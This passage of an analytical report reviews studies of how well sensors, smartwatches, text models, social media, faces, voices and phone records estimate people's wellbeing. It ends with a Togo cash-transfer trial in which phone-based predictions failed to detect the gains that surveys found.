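The jump from 1 to 51 per cent comes from knowing each patient's average, not from the sensors. Some patients feel bad most of the time and others seldom do, so the person-mean baseline already predicts how a patient will feel on a given afternoon fairly well. Sensor data added almost nothing. Even the best model in the study, a random forest with an adjustment for each patient, reached only 52.0 per cent. Saying that a model using smartwatch data explains half the variation in patients' distress would be accurate but misleading, because a clinic could do almost as well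 by asking each patient a few dozen questions, without using the watch.

Whether this matters depends on what the estimate is for. A user's average mood is the same every evening, so it can't help a video service learn which evenings of viewing come before low moods. The service needs the departures from that average, which the sensors failed to predict.

Earlier work looked more promising. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine long studies published between 2012 and 2022. Four of them reported that phones and wearables predicted depression with 81 to 91 per cent accuracy. These figures mean little without a baseline. If someone is well on 85 days out of 100, a program that always predicts "well" is right 85 per cent of the time.

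### People's answers as the yardstick

Researchers train the models on people's own reports of how they feel and test them against the same kind of report, so these tests can't show that a model is more accurate than self-report. Suppose the student nurse's watch indicates that she is tense, but she answers that she is calm. The test counts the watch as wrong. Advocates of bodily measures would say that the watch may be right, but to show that, they would need a measure of tension more trustworthy than her answer, and there is no agreed one.

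Some of the error in people's answers is random. If a person rates four similar emotions and the ratings do not move together, part of each rating is noise. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that is not this kind of noise, and even a perfect sensor's correlation with the score cannot exceed the square root of that reliability. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) estimated a reliability of 0.64 for the ups and downs in participants' reported negative affect, so a perfect sensor would have had a correlation of 0.8 with them.

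Other errors are consistent, so measures of reliability do not detect them. One person may reserve the top score for events such as weddings, while another gives it after a good lunch. Someone asked to rate her whole life may give a lower score because she is having a bad afternoon. Questions about weeks or months are also subject to recall bias, which Zhu and colleagues note is especially strong among patients. Asking people about the last hour reduces this bias but burdens them, and they typically miss about 30 per cent of the prompts.

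Random error in patients' ratings makes a model look less accurate than it is, but consistent rating habits can make it look more accurate. If a patient never goes above 5 on the scale, the person-mean baseline and any model given her earlier answers will reflect that habit. So part of the 51 per cent in the Berlin study may reflect how patients use a seven-point scale rather than how they feel.

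People answer questions about their wellbeing much less consistently than questions about their medical conditions. In *OpenMHC*, a large study of wearables by Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), 98.5 per cent of participants who answered twice whether they had diabetes gave the same answer about four months apart. For a question about their sense of purpose, only 31 per cent did. People's sense of purpose does change, so the other 69 per cent were not all mistaken, but two answers alone cannot show whether someone's life changed or the way she filled in the form did.

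### What a phone adds to a person's own average

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of phone data from that of the person's history. For 14 days, 133 adults from the St Louis area rated four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions five times a day. A phone app recorded their location, calls and screen time. The researchers tested each model on each person's last four surveys.

Participants' average ratings alone explained 40.2 per cent of the variance in negative affect and 36.1 per cent in positive affect. Models given the phone data, but not whose phone it came from, explained 4.6 per cent for negative affect and 10.8 per cent for positive. The full model, a neural network that combined the phone data with each person's average and recent ratings, explained 45.2 per cent of the variance in negative affect. Its typical error was 0.62 points on the seven-point scale, compared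 with 0.66 for the averages alone. For positive affect, the full model explained 32.5 per cent, less than the averages alone, with practically the same typical error.

The gain for negative affect is statistically reliable but may be somewhat overstated. The researchers tried twelve versions of the phone data (six time windows, with and without the places that participants had named as home, work and so on) and reported the one that did best on the test surveys. They also did not run the same network without phone data, so some of the gain might come from recent ratings. Someone who is frustrated at noon is often still frustrated at three. However, a different network that used only past ratings did no better than the baseline for negative affect, which is some evidence against this explanation.

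Noisy answers explain only part of the shortfall. The baseline left about 60 per cent of the variance in negative affect unexplained. If 64 per cent of that is real movement in people's feelings, a perfect sensor could have added about 38 percentage points, but the full model added five. This calculation is rough because the reliability estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a better sensor could explain much more of the variance.

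Single signals were weaker still. People felt slightly worse after an hour with more phone calls, and slightly better after a day in more varied places or with less time at work. None of these links had a standardised strength above 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Summarising the phone data over the last two days instead of the last hour made no reliable difference to the full model.

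### Reading strangers

Asking everyone for two weeks of ratings defeats part of the purpose of passive sensing, so some researchers try to do without them. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave Apple Watches to people with moderate to severe depression. They fitted models to data from 195 participants and tested them on 50 others, using only sensor data to predict how those people felt. Participants answered 15 questions about their current feelings, such as whether they were sad or were looking forward to something.

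The models did slightly better than chance on 12 of the 15 questions. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" moment higher than a randomly chosen "no" moment, so guessing would get 0.5. The best result was 0.586, for feeling energetic, and sadness reached 0.573. Happiness, at 0.508, was one of the three questions on which the models did no better than chance. They did better at extremes, scoring 0.710 at telling "extremely sad" from "not at all sad".

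Some of this small success may come from recognising types of people. One of the most useful signals was Apple's estimate of the energy a body burns at rest, which differs between men and women. Akre-Bhide and colleagues suggest that the models may have used it to infer the wearer's sex. Predictions for the question about meaning and purpose tended to be reversed among participants who had the most trouble feeling pleasure.

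OpenMHC is a much bigger test of the same kind. Schuetz and colleagues released more than 67 million hours of recordings from 11,894 people who had used a Stanford heart-health app on their iPhones, many of them with an Apple Watch. The recordings have up to 19 channels, including steps, heart rate, sleep and workouts. The researchers trained eight models to predict 32 facts about people, five of them about wellbeing, and tested them on people the models had not seen. The table shows the best correlation any model achieved for some of these facts. Those for wellbeing are rank correlations, which measure how well a model puts people in order.

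| What the models predicted | Best correlation |
|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.77 |
| Body mass index | 0.71 |
| Age | 0.59 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.26 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.21 |
| Feeling worried | 0.16 |
| Total cholesterol | 0.16 |
| Feeling that one's activities are worthwhile | 0.15 |
| Feeling happy | 0.14 |
| Feeling depressed | 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.21, a model shown two people would pick the more satisfied one roughly 57 times in 100. For body weight, the best model would pick the heavier one about 78 times in 100. The 57 overstates what the watch data contributes, because the best model for life satisfaction and for happiness was also the only one of the eight to receive the person's age, sex and body mass index. It was the simplest of the eight, a linear formula that used the average and spread of each channel.

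Schuetz and colleagues measured the other models by how much they reduced the linear formula's error. The best overall was LSM-2, their own reconstruction of a Google model. It cut the error by 27 per cent for vital signs and blood measurements and by 14 per cent for sleep and lifestyle, but by only 1.6 per cent for wellbeing (with a margin of error from about −4 to +7). The comparison is a little unfair to LSM-2, because the linear formula used people's age, sex and body mass index to predict wellbeing but not to predict weight. The correlations in the table avoid that problem and show a similar gap.

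Some aspects of physical health were also hard to predict. Cholesterol was about as hard as worry, and across 12 medical conditions and risks, no model improved on the linear formula. Watches are good at estimating age and build, which affect how people move and how their hearts beat. Feelings, like many other things, seem to leave only a faint trace in movement and heart data.

The results may be weak partly because some participants barely wore the watch. The median participant contributed only eight days of data, and LSM-2's lead on wellbeing rose to 6.6 per cent among the 620 test participants with at least one well-recorded week. Another limit of the data is that 77 per cent of participants were men.

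Low correlations matter less to someone who only wants to describe a population. A health ministry that averages over 100,000 people can tolerate large individual errors, but not shared ones, such as those from a heatwave that raises pulses across the country. The model may also be less accurate for people unlike those whose data trained it. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that do well within one study often do little better than a simple baseline on another group, because people, institutions and recording methods differ, and because events such as the Covid pandemic change normal behaviour.

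### One person for a year

Results averaged over many people can hide a few whose feelings sensors track well. Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, therefore built a separate model for each of 11 adults with recurrent depression in Frankfurt. Every evening for up to a year, the participants rated two core symptoms on scales that added up to 20 points and spoke into their phones for up to a minute. Their devices also recorded sleep, movement, heart rhythm, calls and app use. Each model was trained on at least 60 days of data and then predicted symptom ratings over a later period of up to 30 days.

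Linear models predicted better than the person's own average for eight of the 11 participants. Random forests did so for a slightly different eight, and neither type of model did so for two participants. Most gains were tiny. For six of the eight people helped by linear models, the typical error fell by less than a quarter of a point out of 20, and for the other two it fell by 0.76 and 1.23 points. Before the study, the researchers had planned to analyse further only models that explained at least 30 per cent of the variance and had a typical error below one point. No participant's model met both conditions, so they used the easier test of beating the average instead.

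For the participant with the biggest gain, the average from earlier months was a very poor guide to later months. An average of the past week's answers might have corrected much of that error. But a service that uses sensors so that it can stop asking questions would not have those answers, so the old average is the right comparison. The sensors' share of the gain is harder to determine, because the models also received the date and could have followed a steady trend without sensor data.

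The important signals varied by person, with app use important for one participant and variation in heart rhythm for two others. For four participants, the models noticeably used gaps in the data, such as days without a watch reading. Schreynemackers and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people stop cooperating with digital monitoring when their symptoms get worse.

Researchers usually exclude people with too many gaps in their data. Hammelrath and colleagues started with 403 patients and dropped 161, mostly for answering too few prompts. Of those dropped, 28 per cent were unfit for work, compared with 19 per cent of those who stayed. A sensor validated on people who answer most prompts may therefore be least accurate for the patients a mental-health service most wants to identify.

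A model can also go out of date. Schreynemackers and colleagues note that routines, treatment, the seasons and life events can all change what a signal means for the same person. The nurse's late nights may mean she is studying in May but has insomnia in August. Someone has to keep asking her how she feels to find out when the meaning has changed. Zhu and colleagues also want to keep asking people how they feel, but because the phone data added so little to people's own ratings.

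### Would more data or better sensors help?

One could argue that these models are small and will improve with scale, as language models did. The strongest case for this so far is *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers trained a foundation model called SensorFM on more than a trillion minutes of recordings from five million people. The model learned by filling in parts of the recordings that the researchers had hidden, so this training required no questionnaires. The researchers then fitted simple formulas on top of the model for 35 health tasks, eight of them in mental health, using data from nearly 14,000 other people.

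On tasks with a numerical answer, the largest version's correlation averaged 0.21 higher than the smallest's, a gap as large as the entire correlation for life satisfaction in OpenMHC. The largest version beat models built on hand-designed features on 34 of the 35 tasks. Models trained this way also need fewer labelled examples, which could help when each person answers only a few dozen questions.

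These results suggest that the OpenMHC correlations may not be a permanent limit. But SensorFM was compared with hand-designed features and with models based only on facts such as age and sex. Both are easier to beat than the person-mean baseline when the aim is to track someone's mood from day to day. A more direct test would repeat the Berlin comparison with SensorFM in place of the hand-designed features, to see whether it improves on predictions from a patient's own average by more than one percentage point.

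There is also some reason to doubt that wellbeing models need more detailed data. Schuetz and colleagues trained LSM-2 on the same people twice, once with a reading for every minute and once with hourly readings. Across all 32 outcomes, the minute-by-minute version did far better, improving on the linear formula by 16.6 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the hourly version. On wellbeing, the hourly version did better, improving on the formula by 8.7 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent. This difference may well be chance, since margins of error on the larger test were about six points, but it does not support the idea that finer readings bring a model closer to how people feel. Even a trillion minutes of pulse readings may not distinguish fear from excitement, since both raise the pulse.

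Better use of existing signals has brought modest gains. Fan and colleagues trained a language model to describe a person's recent behaviour in words and then predict anxiety and depression from that description alone. They hoped that descriptions such as "sleep has become irregular" would carry over to new groups better than raw numbers do. On groups the model had not seen, its errors were 3 to 10 per cent smaller than those of the best conventional methods.

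Some researchers try to measure something closer to the feeling itself. A group led by Makiko Yamada at Japan's National Institutes for Quantum Science and Technology in Chiba uses machine learning to estimate mental wellbeing and resilience from brain scans, eye movements, pupil size and other bodily signals. The project is called Maemuki, roughly "forward-facing", because it looks for traits that help people handle hardship rather than aiming for constant happiness. The group has tested a prototype called Body2Positive and a virtual forest walk that pairs the visitor's estimated mood with the sound of songbirds or crows.

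In November 2026 the work was at an early stage, and the researchers were still working out which signals reliably reflect an individual's state. They also rely on people's own reports of how they feel, so brain scans are judged by the same standard as watches. Nobody can wear a scanner through a working day, so the laboratory findings will have to carry over to a signal that a portable device can record, such as pupil size or pulse. That signal will then have to predict the wearer's feelings better than the wearer's own average does.

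## How well AI reads wellbeing from text, voices and faces

Words often give the reason for a feeling as well as the feeling itself. When a watch records that the student nurse's pulse is fast, she can write that she is frightened of failing her exam, or that an old friend is on her way over. The best text-based estimates of wellbeing come much closer to people's own ratings than any from phones and watches, but how close depends heavily on what people wrote about and whether anyone had asked them to.

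### From an answer to a score

*Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (Kjell, Sikström and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 608 Americans who were asked whether, overall, they were satisfied with their lives and whether they were in harmony. Participants answered each question twice, once in ten descriptive words and once in a paragraph of about 70 words. They then filled in a standard five-item rating scale for satisfaction and another for harmony.

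The researchers used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn the answers into scores. BERT converts each word into a list of 1,024 numbers that depends on the words around it, so "great" gets different numbers in "I feel great" and "a great personal loss". The researchers combined the lists for the words in each answer into one, then fitted a regression that weights each number to predict people's scores on the rating scale. The regression penalises large weights so that it doesn't simply memorise individual answers. They fitted it on nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested it on everyone.

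Estimates from all four answers correlated at 0.80 with the life-satisfaction scale and 0.85 with the harmony scale. The paragraph about satisfaction alone gave a correlation of 0.74, but this fell to 0.59 when BERT processed each word in isolation, so much of the information came from how the words were combined.

Kjell and colleagues describe these results as close to the theoretical upper limit, because people's scores on the satisfaction scale correlate at only 0.82 to 0.84 when they fill it in twice. But a noise-free measure could reach the square root of that reliability, or about 0.91, so this comparison makes the model look better than it is. Participants also wrote their answers and filled in the scales in one sitting, which typically took 15 to 20 minutes, so a passing bad mood would have lowered both. The model's estimates of satisfaction and harmony were nearly interchangeable,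 correlating at 0.96, while people's actual scores correlated at 0.85. A dashboard that displayed both estimates would therefore give little more information than one that displayed either alone.

Later researchers using BERT could not match these figures. *Predicting Psychological and Subjective Well-being through Language-based Assessment* (Mesquiti, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) analysed spoken and written answers about life satisfaction and autonomy from three studies. BERT's correlations with participants' questionnaire scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.63. GPT-4, a larger model from 2023, reached 0.75 for life satisfaction but only 0.49 for autonomy. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so neither of its results is an upper limit.

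The gap between the two figures matters if someone optimises the estimates. In the four-attribute example, a correlation of 0.49 would give autonomy a fitted weight of 0.24. If the other three goods were measured perfectly, that weight would be low enough for the optimiser to drive autonomy to its floor. The loss would be much smaller if they were measured only as well as GPT-4 measures life satisfaction.

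A high correlation with a rating scale may also partly reflect how people present themselves, since someone who exaggerates on a scale may exaggerate in a paragraph too. Hobbs and Ong (2023), in *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much*, looked for evidence that did not depend on ratings. Participants in a national study had described what they do to make life go well. A language model with no exposure to the rating scales estimated how likely each answer was to be about thriving, struggling or suffering. The wellbeing scales were far more closely related to people's ratings of their own personality than the text scores were, but both were about equally related to health, wealth and family ties. This suggests that some of the scales' apparent precision comes from consistency in how people fill in forms.

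The model in that study consistently and wrongly associated mentions of religion with lower wellbeing. Hobbs and Ong suggest that people usually write about prayer during a crisis, whereas these respondents were often describing a daily routine. Human readers, who knew what the respondents had been asked, did not make this mistake.

### Descriptions of a day

A model can easily score a direct answer such as "I am very satisfied with my life", but wellbeing is harder to estimate from ordinary messages. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) tested twelve language models on transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about a typical day in the Covid lockdown. The models were given instructions but no examples, and estimated each speaker's score on a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose, relationships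 and other parts of eudaimonic wellbeing. The best statistically significant correlation between the estimates and the questionnaire scores was 0.44.

Loweimi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.8, but only after dropping the quarter of recordings with estimates furthest from the right answer. This would make any model look better. If scores are normally distributed, random guesses with the right average and spread would reach about 0.46 after the same trimming, and a model with a correlation of 0.44 would reach 0.75. The researchers argue, plausibly, that some recordings were too short to judge, but to test that, they would need to sort the recordings by length. All twelve models also rated the speakers as worse off, on average, than the speakers rated themselves, by 5.5 to 38 points on a scale from 18 to 126.

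That study compared people with one another rather than following them from day to day. Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations*, studied 120 American service workers who wrote two or three sentences about their feelings up to three times a day. The models' estimates correlated at about 0.6 with mental health measures such as depression and anxiety, but at best 0.39 with passing states such as mood and craving. Differences between people accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in how pleasant the workers felt, so the workers' long-run averages would correlate at about 0.54 with their individual ratings. The models did not have those averages, but a service with regular users could.

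The most encouraging result for dense sensing comes from a very small study that followed individuals over time. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) collected 652 short diary entries over six months from 11 employees of a Japanese electronics manufacturer, each with a happiness rating from 0 to 10. A language model small enough to run on a company's own computers estimated each rating from the text. The researchers calculated the correlation between estimated and actual ratings separately for each employee, so the model could not do better by recognising who was generally cheerful. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.81, with a median of 0.64. That median corresponds to about 40 per cent of the day-to-day variation in a person's ratings, while phone data in the St Louis study added only five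 percentage points to what people's averages explained.

The model followed changes better than it judged levels. Its typical error, weighted toward large misses, was 2.07 points. Always guessing each employee's own average would have given an error of about 1.46, judging by how much the ratings varied. Asking employees a few direct questions could correct the model's levels, and it would then probably beat those guesses.

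The figures are uncertain because the study had only 11 employees, and the method failed for some of them. One rated every day an 8, which left no changes to predict. Another began many entries with the same phrase about a nice day, and the estimates were unrelated to the ratings. Several wrote less as the months passed. All of them wrote the diary entry and gave the rating together, so the entry and the rating may have influenced each other. Still, a diary entry can include the reason for a bad day, which a pulse reading cannot. Hayashi and colleagues give the example of an employee who gets nothing done because the Wi-Fi is down, a problem the employer can fix. They warn that using the scores to assess staff could discourage honest writing.

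### Posts that nobody asked for

Most text people produce is not a diary or an answer to a question about their lives. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* (Bonner, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the Facebook posts of 2,644 American employees with their answers to a questionnaire. Estimates from the posts correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.27 for happiness and 0.29 for meaning. For both, the posts added nothing reliable to what age, gender, income and education predicted. They did add something for psychological richness, which is having a varied and interesting life. *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found a correlation of 0.36 for life satisfaction. Both studies used word categories, topics and emotion scores, and a current language model might find more in the same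 posts.

Posts might still be useful for describing whole populations, where errors about individuals matter less. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, tested this with more than a billion tweets and 1.73 million answers to Gallup's wellbeing survey, covering 1,208 US counties. A standard method counts how often people use words from a list of positive terms. Counties where people used more of these words tended to have lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. Another popular method, which averages happiness ratings for some 10,000 common words, gave a correlation of −0.27.

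A few very common words caused most of the problem. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words counted, and people used them more in poorer counties, especially in the South. Suppose positive words make up 5 per cent of what people post in a prosperous county and 6 per cent in a poorer one, where more people write "lol". Within each county, people may use slightly more positive words when they feel better. Averaging over the county cancels this individual variation and leaves the difference in local word use, so the poorer county looks happier. Among 2,321 individual Facebook users, the same word list had a correlation of 0.04 with wellbeing, which is weak but not negative.

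This error was negatively correlated with wellbeing, unlike the shared error in the averaging example, so collecting more tweets made the wrong answer more certain. Removing three words from the list changed its correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13.

Models trained on the counties' own survey results did much better, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. They could learn that people mention mortgages and taxes more often in places where life is going well, even though neither word is cheerful. But an index of income and education had a correlation of 0.59 with life satisfaction by itself, and controlling for it removed most of the tweets' predictive power. Such a model may describe counties well but be a poor way to evaluate a policy. A new youth club could make a poor county happier without making its residents post more about mortgages, so the model could miss the improvement.

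Facebook once published a happiness index based on counts of positive and negative words in millions of status updates a day. It rose at weekends and on national holidays, as one would expect of a measure of mood. Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2012), in *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, compared the index for a year with a life-satisfaction scale that an average of 34 users completed each day. They found no significant correlation whether they grouped the data by day, month or half-year, and the coefficient was negative. They concluded that the index measured neither mood nor wellbeing.

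That verdict is a little too strong. An average of 34 people is very noisy, and a nation's life satisfaction hardly changes from day to day, so even a good index might have failed the daily test. Mood can also rise at the weekend even if no one's view of their life changes. But the holiday peaks are weak evidence for the index, since someone who writes "happy Thanksgiving" adds a positive word whatever her mood.

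### Estimating life satisfaction in 64 countries

Some researchers have suggested that language models could estimate wellbeing in places without good surveys, using only basic facts about the people there. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Four models received a 46-item profile of each person, including income, health, religion and how free the person felt, and estimated the person's life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale. The profiles included none of the person's own writing.

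The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression fitted to other people in the same survey. Errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the group that governments most want to find. The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, national averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models put most countries within half a point. They overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya and underestimated it in Mexico, Colombia and Peru.

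The models also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and to how free people felt. Autonomy was the weak point in the text studies too. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models judge by how often ideas appear together in writing, most of which comes from rich countries. To test this, they gave the models invented research on imaginary experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices, and asked about other such experiences described in similar words. Three of the four models interpolated smoothly based on the wording. A sensible person with no other information might do the same, so the experiment is weak evidence about why the models misjudged education.

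The four models were small or mid-sized, from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Telling one model that life satisfaction tends to be lower in sub-Saharan Africa reduced its errors there, but also changed its estimates for countries the instruction did not cover. A small local survey could supply the same information more precisely.

### Faces and voices

Cameras and microphones could collect signals from people who write nothing, but researchers disagree about whether a face reveals a feeling. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists with different views on the subject reviewed the research on six emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but far from always. On average, people scowled in about 30 per cent of angry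 moments. People also scowl when concentrating or confused.

Suppose the nurse is angry 5 per cent of the time. She scowls in 30 per cent of those moments and, because she is studying, in 10 per cent of all the others. A camera that treats every scowl as anger will miss 70 per cent of her anger, and only about one scowl in seven will reflect anger. Even a perfect scowl detector would make these errors, because her scowls are only weakly related to her anger.

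Cowen and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). Using neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, they found that particular expressions tended to accompany particular situations, with about 70 per cent of the pattern shared across world regions. Nobody had asked the people in the videos how they felt, so the result links faces to situations rather than to feelings. It is compatible with the review's finding, because expressions can follow a regular pattern across millions of people while a single scowl remains poor evidence of what that person feels. The review leaves open how well a system could do if it also had information about the situation and the person's words and habits.

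Loudness and pitch reveal more about how stirred up a speaker is than about whether the feeling is pleasant. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wagner et al., 2023) found that newer speech models had largely closed this gap. Tests indicated that the models did so by picking up what speakers said, even though they received only sound. The models were trained to match the judgements of listeners, who may be wrong about what the speaker feels.

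*The Language of Well-Being* (2020) compared recordings of volunteers' daily conversations with their experience-sampling reports and found that counts of positive and negative words did not reliably match the speakers' emotions. People discuss bad news cheerfully and say "good" without meaning much by it. A language model that follows the whole conversation should do better than a word count, but its developers would have to validate it on conversations, because a model that works on written answers may not work on speech.

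### Predicting the average viewer

A video service could also predict how viewers feel from the video itself, without observing them. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed people 61,046 silent clips, averaging about 14 seconds, and asked which of 27 emotions each clip most strongly evoked. About 13 people judged each clip, and video models learned to predict the distribution of answers. For a second collection of 26,670 videos, people ranked clips by pleasantness, and the models learned to score more pleasant clips higher. Mazeika and colleagues found the models surprisingly reliable, with room for improvement, but advised against using the data in real services because the viewers did not represent the world's cultures.

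Predicting how a group of viewers will react to a clip is a different task from reading one person's wellbeing. For one clip, 79 per cent of viewers reported amusement and 7 per cent, a single viewer, reported pain on behalf of the person shown. A model could predict those percentages perfectly without being able to predict whether the nurse would laugh or wince. But it needs no access to her pulse, face or messages, and a service could use it to rank disaster clips lower for everyone, which might well help her sleep.

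Mazeika and colleagues treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing, which fits hedonic theories better than other theories of wellbeing. The ratings also describe how people felt during a few seconds of watching, but the harm to her comes from hours of such clips and appears the next morning.

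## Randomised trials of whether sensed data can detect a change in people's lives

A charity that gives people money wants to know whether the money makes them better off. The most reliable test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the money first. If the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, the difference is the effect of the money. Trials usually measure it with surveys, which are slow and expensive, so several research teams have checked whether phone records or satellite images show the same difference.

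### Levels and changes

Suppose half the households in a district live under tin roofs and half under thatch. Asked to rate how well they have been eating from 0 to 10, the tin-roofed households average 7 and the thatched ones 3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A model given only the roof type predicts 7 for every tin-roofed household and 3 for every thatched one. These predictions explain 80 per cent of the variance in the households' answers and have a correlation of 0.89 with them, far better than any prediction of wellbeing from a watch or phone.

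The charity now gives food to a random half of the households, and their scores rise by a full point. Nobody replaces a roof in the meantime, so the model's predictions stay the same and its estimate of the effect is zero. A different signal might show only how far a household is above or below the usual score for its type of roof, perhaps because it tracks recent spending at the market. That signal would show the whole gain, even though it explains just 20 per cent of the variance, a correlation of 0.45, and would be a poor way to decide who needs food.

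Even a signal that does respond will usually understate the effect, as Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) explain in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. A model trained to keep its errors small hedges. If it has seen thousands of places with a wealth score of about 70 and only one with a score of 80, it will predict less than 80 for the next place that looks like the rich one. In the simplest case,

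prediction = k × true value + m + noise,

where m is a constant and k is less than 1. A trial that compares predictions instead of true values then finds, on average, only k times the true effect. For a well-calibrated model, k is about equal to the share of variance explained. The best satellite models of wealth explain nearly 80 per cent of the variance, so they would miss about a fifth of an effect.

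Pettersson and colleagues show that researchers can correct this by estimating k from places where they know both the prediction and the truth, and then dividing by k. The correction assumes that a one-point gain from the programme changes the prediction as much as an ordinary one-point difference between households does. In the roof example, the gain doesn't change the prediction at all, so dividing by 0.8 still gives an estimate of zero.

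### Cash transfers in Togo

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, used a large randomised trial to test whether phone records could detect the effects of cash payments. During the Covid pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly sent poor people in rural areas five monthly payments of about $14 through a programme called Novissi. To qualify, people had to be registered to vote in one of the country's 100 poorest cantons (small districts), and a model had to estimate from their phone records that they lived on less than $1.25 a day.

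The researchers randomly assigned 27,673 people to receive the payments straight away and 21,410 to receive the same total later. The second group did not know that any money was coming. In May 2021, before anyone in that group had been paid, interviewers called 24,294 participants without knowing which group each was in, and obtained 9,511 usable interviews.

The interviews showed small gains in food security and mental health, and weaker evidence of a gain in how people rated their own economic status. The largest gain, in mental health, was 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

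To look for the same gains in phone records, Aiken and colleagues calculated 824 measures of how each person used a phone, covering calls, texts, contacts, movements and data use. They trained one set of models on a survey conducted before the programme and used it to make predictions from phone records collected during the programme, so this set needed no later survey. They trained a second set on the May 2021 interviews and used it to make predictions for everyone in the trial, including people who had not been interviewed. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and its last column shows how much of the variance in people's answers the second set explained.

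| Outcome | Effect in surveys | Phone records, earlier survey | Phone records, May 2021 survey | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 | 0.8% |
| Mental health | 0.072 | not in survey | 0.028 | 0.2% |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| Access to health care | 0.010 | not in survey | 0.021 | 0.7% |
| All seven outcomes combined | 0.061 | not in survey | 0.015 | 2.6% |

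Phone records did contain information about poverty. Before the programme, the models' estimates had a correlation of 0.38 with a poverty score based on 12 facts about a household, and an earlier model trained on a national survey had reached 0.46. The phone records predicted this score better than they predicted the other outcomes, but according to the surveys, the payments did not change it, as one would expect when a family receives about $70 in total.

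The estimated gain in mental health probably does not mean that the predictions detected part of the true gain. If predictions are rescaled to have the same spread as people's answers, k equals the correlation between the two. For mental health that correlation was only about 0.04, so a true gain of 0.072 should have appeared as a gain of about 0.003, but the estimate was 0.028, nine times as large. The difference may be due to chance, or the money may have changed people's phone use in ways unrelated to their mental health. According to *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in trials of anti-poverty programmes, recipients made slightly more calls and used their phones on more days. The phone records also suggested a gain in access to health care, for which the surveys found no clear effect.

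For food security, the correlation was about 0.09, so the true gain should have appeared as 0.006. The estimate was 0.005, with a margin of error of about 0.025. A trial would need close to a million people to detect a difference of 0.006 reliably.

### Why the phone records missed the gains

Aiken and colleagues first consider whether people's answers were too noisy to predict. They doubt it, because the same answers revealed the programme's effects. That argument is weak, since averaging over thousands of interviews can reveal an effect even when individual answers are very noisy. Their second argument is better. They trained a model to predict who had received the payments, a fact they knew without error. It scored between 0.515 and 0.522 on AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5, so the payments had barely changed how people used their phones.

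That model excluded mobile money records because the programme made its payments that way. When the researchers added those records, the score rose to 0.998. A wellbeing model with access to them might have shown an improvement for every recipient, even one who was robbed on the way home from collecting the cash.

Another problem was that the participants were so alike that a new model had few differences to learn from. Everyone lived in a poor canton and had been classed as poor by an earlier model. In previous work in Togo, the correlation between phone-based estimates and poverty was 0.46 nationally but 0.31 in rural areas. The participants' similarity doesn't explain why the models predicted poverty better than food security among the same people. Aiken and colleagues suggest that location is part of the reason. Phone records show which cell towers a person uses, and poverty varied much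 more from canton to canton than food security or mental health did. Poverty may also affect phone use through purchases that take years to afford, such as a smartphone, whereas a month of better meals may not show up in call records.

Models also go out of date. A poverty model trained on the May 2021 interviews explained 4.9 per cent of the variance, but one trained on the survey from nine months earlier explained 3.0 per cent.

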